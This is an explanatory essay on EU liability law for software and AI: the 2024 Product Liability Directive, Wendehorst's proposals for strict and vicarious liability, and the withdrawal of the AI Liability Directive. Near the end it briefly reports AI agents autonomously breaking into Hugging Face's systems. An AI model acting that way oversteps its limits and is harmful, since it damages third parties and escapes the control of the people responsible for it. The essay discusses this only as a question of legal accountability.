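Principle 5(2) would help the victim if the producers had recommended the three components for joint use, but the 2024 Directive has no similar rule. The European Law Institute gives a starker example, in which the victim has proved both a defect in the software and a flaw in the hardware but cannot show which caused the harm. The outcome then depends on national law, which varies considerably between countries.

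The new rules on proof may fill part of the gap. Under Article 10, a court can presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving it, for example because of technical complexity, and shows that it is likely. This works well when the evidence points mostly to the hub, but may not when all three components are equally suspect, since it is hard to call any one of them the likely cause.

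### What the Institute criticised

A team chaired by Wendehorst wrote the European Law Institute's comments on the 2022 draft. The Institute welcomed the draft, especially the inclusion of software and AI, and called it "a solid foundation". The Institute's main complaint about the opening articles was that the draft left recourse to national law. Recourse is the right of a company that has compensated a victim to recover the money from another liable company.

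Suppose the mower's manufacturer loses to the neighbour because the court presumes a defect in the navigation software. The manufacturer then sues the software supplier, but national law may offer no such presumption for claims between companies, so the manufacturer may lose again on the same facts. The Institute wanted similar rules of evidence in both cases, with some discretion for judges because companies usually know more than victims do. It also wanted compatible time limits, and conditions no less favourable than those for comparable domestic claims. These requests are sensible, but it is unclear whether they would have stopped software suppliers from excluding recourse by contract.

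The Institute had also proposed EU-wide liability for companies that break product safety law. The legislator did not take this up.

### Social media and chatbots

The Institute's 2026 paper, of which Wendehorst is a main author, is about whether the 2024 Directive covers social media and AI chatbots. The question arose from thousands of lawsuits in the United States over addiction, depression and suicide. In one, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for the design of their platforms and for failing to warn users. Similar claims will probably reach European courts, which will first have to decide whether social media and chatbots are products.

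The difficulty is that the 2024 Directive covers software supplied as an online service but does not cover services as such. The European Law Institute suggests asking who is really using the software, and compares someone driving their own car with someone taking a taxi. It proposes four criteria:

- who chose this software for the purpose
- who decides when to run it
- who feeds it instructions or data
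- who is the first to check the result

A companion chatbot is a product by these criteria, because the user does all four. A social media feed is more like the taxi, because the platform chooses and runs the program that selects the posts.

The platform may still be liable as the manufacturer of that program. In *Veedfald* (2001), the EU's Court of Justice applied product liability to a defective fluid that a hospital had made for use in its own healthcare service. By analogy, a platform that writes its own selection software could be liable for a defect in it even if the platform as a whole is a service. The Institute is unsure whether the Court would extend the case to software so closely tied to a service. It has greater doubts about a third route, which treats the platform's app as the product and everything behind it as a related service.

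Even if the software is a product, its maker is not liable for mere information that it displays. The Institute illustrates this with a home remedy for a skin disease, a horseradish poultice that should stay on for eight minutes. A user posts the remedy on a platform but mistypes the time as eight hours, and a reader who follows the post injures their skin. The directive does not apply if the platform merely displayed the post, but the platform can be liable if its AI wrote the recipe. It can also be liable if several correct versions were available but the AI picked the incorrect one because its training made it prefer long treatment times.

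Claimants would face other obstacles. Anxiety that falls short of a medically recognised condition does not count as damage, and neither does money lost through bad investment software. National courts will also have to decide whether the public is entitled to expect that a chatbot will never encourage suicide.

Causation may be the hardest part, because the immediate cause of the harm is the user's own act. Under Principle 13, people's foreseeable reactions to software count as part of its operation, so a producer could not disclaim responsibility for a user's predictable response. The 2024 Directive has no such rule, and whether the user's decision breaks the causal link depends on which country the family sues in.

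## What did Wendehorst propose for harm caused by AI, and what became of the AI Liability Directive?

Treating software as a product does not help everyone whom AI harms. A program that learned from data can react badly to a situation nobody foresaw, and even its developers may be unable to explain why. The victim then has trouble proving that the program was defective or that anybody was careless. Other victims have no injury, such as a woman rejected by a recruitment program because of her sex. She would normally get no compensation under the 2024 Directive, however obvious the bias was.

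Wendehorst also took up these problems without Duller. She wrote most of her book chapter on AI liability in spring 2021, a few months after finishing the study, and published it in 2022. *AI liability in Europe* (Wendehorst, 2022), an explainer for the British research organisation the Ada Lovelace Institute, covered the options again. It came out in September 2022, shortly before the Commission published its proposal.

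Nobody knew then how often victims would go without compensation. In its impact assessment for the AI Liability Directive, the European Commission acknowledged that no court case had yet shown the problem, because most of the AI systems that worried it were not on the market. It also accepted that programs following fixed rules leave victims no worse off than other software does.

### Safety risks and fundamental rights risks

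In the chapter, Wendehorst divides the dangers of AI into two groups. *Safety risks* are death, injury and damage to property. She adds damage to data and to other computer systems, because a business that loses customer records from the cloud is no better off than one that loses the hard disk they were on. *Fundamental rights risks* include discrimination, manipulation and exploitation, as well as harm to society, such as threats to democracy. Purely financial losses, for example when AI manipulates people into buying overpriced goods, are closer to the second group.

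Wendehorst admits that the line between safety risks and fundamental rights risks is blurred, for instance between diagnosed depression and mere stress. She still thinks the distinction matters, because most liability law concentrates on safety risks, while fundamental rights risks are much more specific to AI.

She also argues that the two groups need different kinds of liability. Under strict liability, it is nearly enough that the defendant's machine caused the harm. That works for a broken leg, which is never an acceptable result in law. It does not work when a recruitment program recommends against a candidate because the others are better qualified, since he loses a salary but nobody has wronged him.

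In her view, the European Parliament overlooked this difference when it adopted its own draft regulation on AI liability in October 2020. The draft covered "significant immaterial harm resulting in a verifiable economic loss", so the unsuccessful candidate could have claimed compensation even if the decision was fair.

Her argument shows that compensation for such losses must depend on something having gone wrong, but not that the victim must prove it. Under existing EU discrimination law, for example, once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the defendant must prove that there was none. Strict liability is therefore unsuitable for fundamental rights risks, but ordinary fault-based liability is not the only alternative.

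### Strict liability for operators

Strict liability helps victims because they don't have to explain what happened inside the machine. Wendehorst gives the example of a smart watering system that floods the premises. The fault may lie in the system itself, in another company's humidity sensor or in the weather data, but the water certainly came from the pipes. If the law made the system's operator strictly liable, the victim would need to show little more than that.

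It is less obvious who the operator is. Wendehorst distinguishes the *frontend operator*, who decides when and where to use the machine, from the *backend operator*, who continuously controls its safety, for instance through updates. For a self-driving car, the owner is the frontend operator and the company that keeps updating the driving software is the backend operator. The Expert Group and the Parliament adopted her terms.

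The Parliament's draft made operators strictly liable for "high-risk" AI systems and required them to take out insurance. The only defence was *force majeure*, an overwhelming outside event. An annex was supposed to list the high-risk systems. An early version met heavy resistance because of its inconsistencies, and the Parliament eventually left the annex blank.

Wendehorst advises against using the AI Act's list of high-risk systems to decide where strict liability applies. Under the Commission's 2021 draft, the list could include a small robot vacuum cleaner or even a toy, just because an independent body had to check the product before sale. Millions of offices would then need insurance for vacuum cleaners that hardly ever hurt anyone. She would limit strict liability to machines that are physically dangerous in themselves, such as large cleaning robots, lawnmowers and delivery vehicles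 in public spaces.

Wendehorst herself raises two problems with even this narrower version. First, it makes little difference to someone run over by a delivery vehicle whether a human or a computer was driving, so the same rule should apply to human drivers, and it would then no longer be a rule about AI. Second, the rule would add few machines, since Wendehorst points out in the explainer that most EU countries already impose strict liability for cars, aircraft and trains. That may leave little more than lawnmowers, cleaning robots and very small drones.

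Wendehorst already questioned in 2020 whether a separate regime was worth the effort, and she thought its main benefit might be symbolic. She suggested that a small change to product liability could achieve much the same result. If a cleaning robot knocked somebody over, the victim would have to show only that it suddenly moved towards them, and that they did not trip over it while it was switched off. They would not have to prove a defect. In the chapter, Wendehorst cites her study with Duller for this idea. The 2024 Directive partly achieves this by requiring courts to presume a defect if the victim proves that an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

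The problem of proof may also be smaller than it sounds. In the explainer, Wendehorst doubts that a judge would ask an injured passer-by to analyse the robot's code, since a robot that suddenly knocks a person over has fairly clearly malfunctioned. This is probably right for robots, but people can't see when a credit scoring system malfunctions.

### Liability for breaking AI rules

Another option, which Wendehorst calls "non-compliance liability", is to make a company pay compensation when it harms someone by breaking a legal duty. The GDPR already has such a rule, while the Commission's draft of the AI Act imposed duties but gave no right to compensation.

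Wendehorst would make a company pay for harm caused by a prohibited AI practice, such as exploiting children's vulnerabilities, but she would not attach liability to every breach. Many of the duties for high-risk AI are precautions, such as keeping records and checking training data, and breaking them does not by itself hurt anybody. If a developer trained a recruitment program on unrepresentative data, a court should presume that the program is defective unless the developer proves otherwise. If a company withholds its records, the court should presume that they would have counted against it.

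Actual inaccuracy or bias is more serious. Wendehorst considers extending product liability to products that lack "fundamental rights safety", which would help the woman whom the recruitment program rejected. This resembles option 1c, which the Commission later turned down. She concedes that such liability would be difficult to design, because the draft AI Act did not say exactly which harmful results its requirements were meant to prevent. The phrase "adverse impact on fundamental rights" is so broad that a judge would find such harm harder to identify than a physical injury.

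### The bank that hides behind its software

In the explainer, Wendehorst argues most strongly for her simplest proposal, that a business using a machine to do a person's job should be liable for the machine's failures as it would be for an employee's. Liability for other people's conduct is called *vicarious liability*. National rules on it differ, and many courts refuse to apply them to machines.

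Wendehorst illustrates the consequences with a bank that refuses credit to a customer because its AI system scored her wrongly. She is temporarily short of cash and has to sell her business below its market price. Suppose it was worth EUR 400,000 and she gets EUR 300,000.

If a clerk had carelessly miscalculated the score, the bank could be liable for the missing EUR 100,000. But the AI system cannot be at fault, and the bank can say that it bought the system from a reputable company, followed the instructions and monitored the results. The customer can't use product liability against the developer either, because she has lost only money. Nobody has to compensate her, and Wendehorst calls this an "accountability gap".

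Under her rule, the bank would be liable for the system to the same extent as for a clerk. In the chapter, Wendehorst again traces the more cautious version of the rule to the study. This version leaves national law as it is and only treats machines the same as human helpers. She also considers a more ambitious EU-wide version, under which a business or public authority would be liable whenever its staff or its AI failed, for any reason, to perform as well as could reasonably be expected. Both versions cover safety risks and fundamental rights risks.

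This is the best of her proposals for fundamental rights risks. It requires something to have gone wrong, so a job candidate who was fairly rejected gets nothing, but victims do not have to identify anyone who was careless. It also removes a perverse advantage of replacing staff with software.

Under Wendehorst's proposal, the customer would still have to show that her score was wrong, which is hard if the bank cannot explain it. The bank would not have to pay for the machine's mistake if national law would not make it pay for a clerk's. Some AI systems do work that no clerk could do. Wendehorst would compare these with other available technology, but a customer would probably need an expensive expert to make that comparison.

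### What the Commission proposed

The European Commission chose a more modest approach. In its proposed *AI Liability Directive*, published on 28 September 2022 together with its draft of the new product liability rules, it kept fault-based liability and tried to make such claims easier to prove.

The European Commission compared three options in its impact assessment. The first was to make claims easier to prove. The second was to do that and also introduce strict liability for certain kinds of AI, possibly with compulsory insurance. The third, which the Commission chose, was to start with the rules on proof and decide about strict liability after a later review.

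The proposed AI Liability Directive contained two main tools. One allowed a court to order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system if the victim had a plausible claim. The order could go only as far as necessary, and trade secrets had to be protected. If the company disobeyed, the court would presume that it had breached its duty of care.

The other was a rebuttable presumption that the defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output, or its failure to produce one. The victim generally had to meet three conditions:

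- The defendant was at fault, by breaching a duty meant to prevent this kind of damage. The victim had to prove this unless the court presumed it.
- It was reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the output.
- The output, or the lack of one, had caused the damage.

In the bank's case, the customer could ask the court for the system's records. If they showed that the bank had fed the system irrelevant data, in breach of the AI Act, the court would presume that the data had led to the wrong score unless the bank proved otherwise. If they showed that the bank had done everything correctly, her claim against it would fail, but she could still sue the developer if it had broken the Act's requirements. In either case, national law would decide whether she could recover a purely financial loss.

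The proposal resembled the last of the four "pillars" in Wendehorst's chapter, where she suggests easing the burden of proof when a company has broken the AI Act. It also avoided a mistake she had found in the Parliament's draft, which presumed fault even against consumers. Under that draft, owners of a smart lawnmower might have had to prove that they had installed every update. The Commission applied its presumption to private users only if they had materially interfered with how the system ran, or had failed to set its operating conditions when they were required and able to do so.

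But the proposal left out her rule on human helpers. This omission matters most when everybody has been careful, and the following table compares the results in that situation.

| Rule | The customer with the wrong credit score | A passer-by whom a large cleaning robot injures |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 Directive | No claim, because she lost only money | Manufacturer pays if the robot was defective |
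| Strict liability for dangerous machines | No claim, because it covers only safety risks | Operator pays |
| Machines treated like human helpers | Bank pays if it would have paid for a clerk's mistake | Operator pays if a human cleaner's similar failure would have made it liable |
| Proposed AI Liability Directive | No help, because nobody was at fault | No help, because nobody was at fault |

### Criticism and influence

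Wendehorst had predicted this weakness in the explainer, where she wrote that making fault easier to prove would not close the accountability gap, because an operator could still escape liability by showing that it had been careful. She expected such rules mainly to push companies to comply with the AI Act. She also warned that the less the new law added to national law, the more reason there would be to question whether it was needed. She had not yet seen the Commission's text, so she was criticizing the general approach, but her criticism fits the proposal well.

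She also pointed out that lawmakers could link liability to the AI Act without a separate directive. The European Law Institute had shown one way to do this in Chapter III of its model directive.

The European Parliamentary Research Service (2023) reported that academics and interested parties also questioned whether the proposal would be effective, fit with the AI Act, or harm innovation.

There is little sign that Wendehorst and Duller's study influenced the proposal. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)496* (2022) lists the Expert Group's 2019 report and three further external studies, on national tort law, consumer behaviour and economics, but not theirs. Wendehorst may have had some influence through the Expert Group, which also supported the rule on human helpers. Yet the Commission did not even include that rule among the options in its 2021 public consultation.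 She thought the most likely reason was that the rule would have affected the responsibilities of too many departments, from consumer protection to discrimination.

### How the proposal failed

Two studies for the Parliament recommended going further than the Commission. The first, a September 2024 study for its research service, recommended replacing the proposal with a regulation on liability for software generally, and discussed combining fault-based with strict liability. This was closer to Wendehorst and Duller's approach than the Commission's proposal was. The second, in July 2025, favoured strict liability for high-risk AI.

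By then the Commission had already announced, in its work programme of 11 February 2025, that it planned to withdraw the directive. *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes the Commission's reason: "No foreseeable agreement". The Commission added that it would consider whether to make another proposal or take a different approach.

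The announcement came just after a summit in Paris where the American vice-president, JD Vance, had criticised European regulation. American pressure may have played a part, but Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the proposal already had poor prospects before the summit. The technology industry was also asking for simpler rules.

The proposal still had some support. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a history of the proposal, Poland wanted to continue working on it while chairing the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, in the first half of 2025. But the Parliament itself was divided, so opposition did not come only from governments. On 20 May its internal market committee voted 32 to 15 for an opinion rejecting the text, as reported in Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*.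 The opinion was only advice to the legal affairs committee, which was in charge of the proposal.

The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025 and published it on 6 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025). The Parliament could have challenged the decision in court, but its legal affairs committee decided against this on 3 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

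### Calls for a revival in 2026

AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, brought liability for harm caused by AI back into discussion. In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026) mentions "rogue artificial intelligence agents autonomously hacking other systems" among Europe's recent troubles.

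On 22 October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that she wanted a law that also covered AI testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full set of rules.

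*European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela defended the withdrawal by saying that the Commission had supported the directive but had met "big reluctance" in the Council. He added that the AI Act and the revised product liability rules already covered some aspects of liability. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who had helped negotiate the AI Act, had objected a few days earlier that fines punish a company without compensating its victims.

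The break-in at Hugging Face is a better example of what is missing than Van Sparrentak's charger, because the 2024 Directive makes software manufacturers liable for injuries on much the same terms as charger manufacturers. Only natural persons can claim under the 2024 Directive, so a company whose systems an AI agent has damaged must rely on a contract or on national law, and will usually have to prove fault. The withdrawn directive might have helped such a company prove that the fault caused the break-in, but the company would still have had to show that somebody was at fault.
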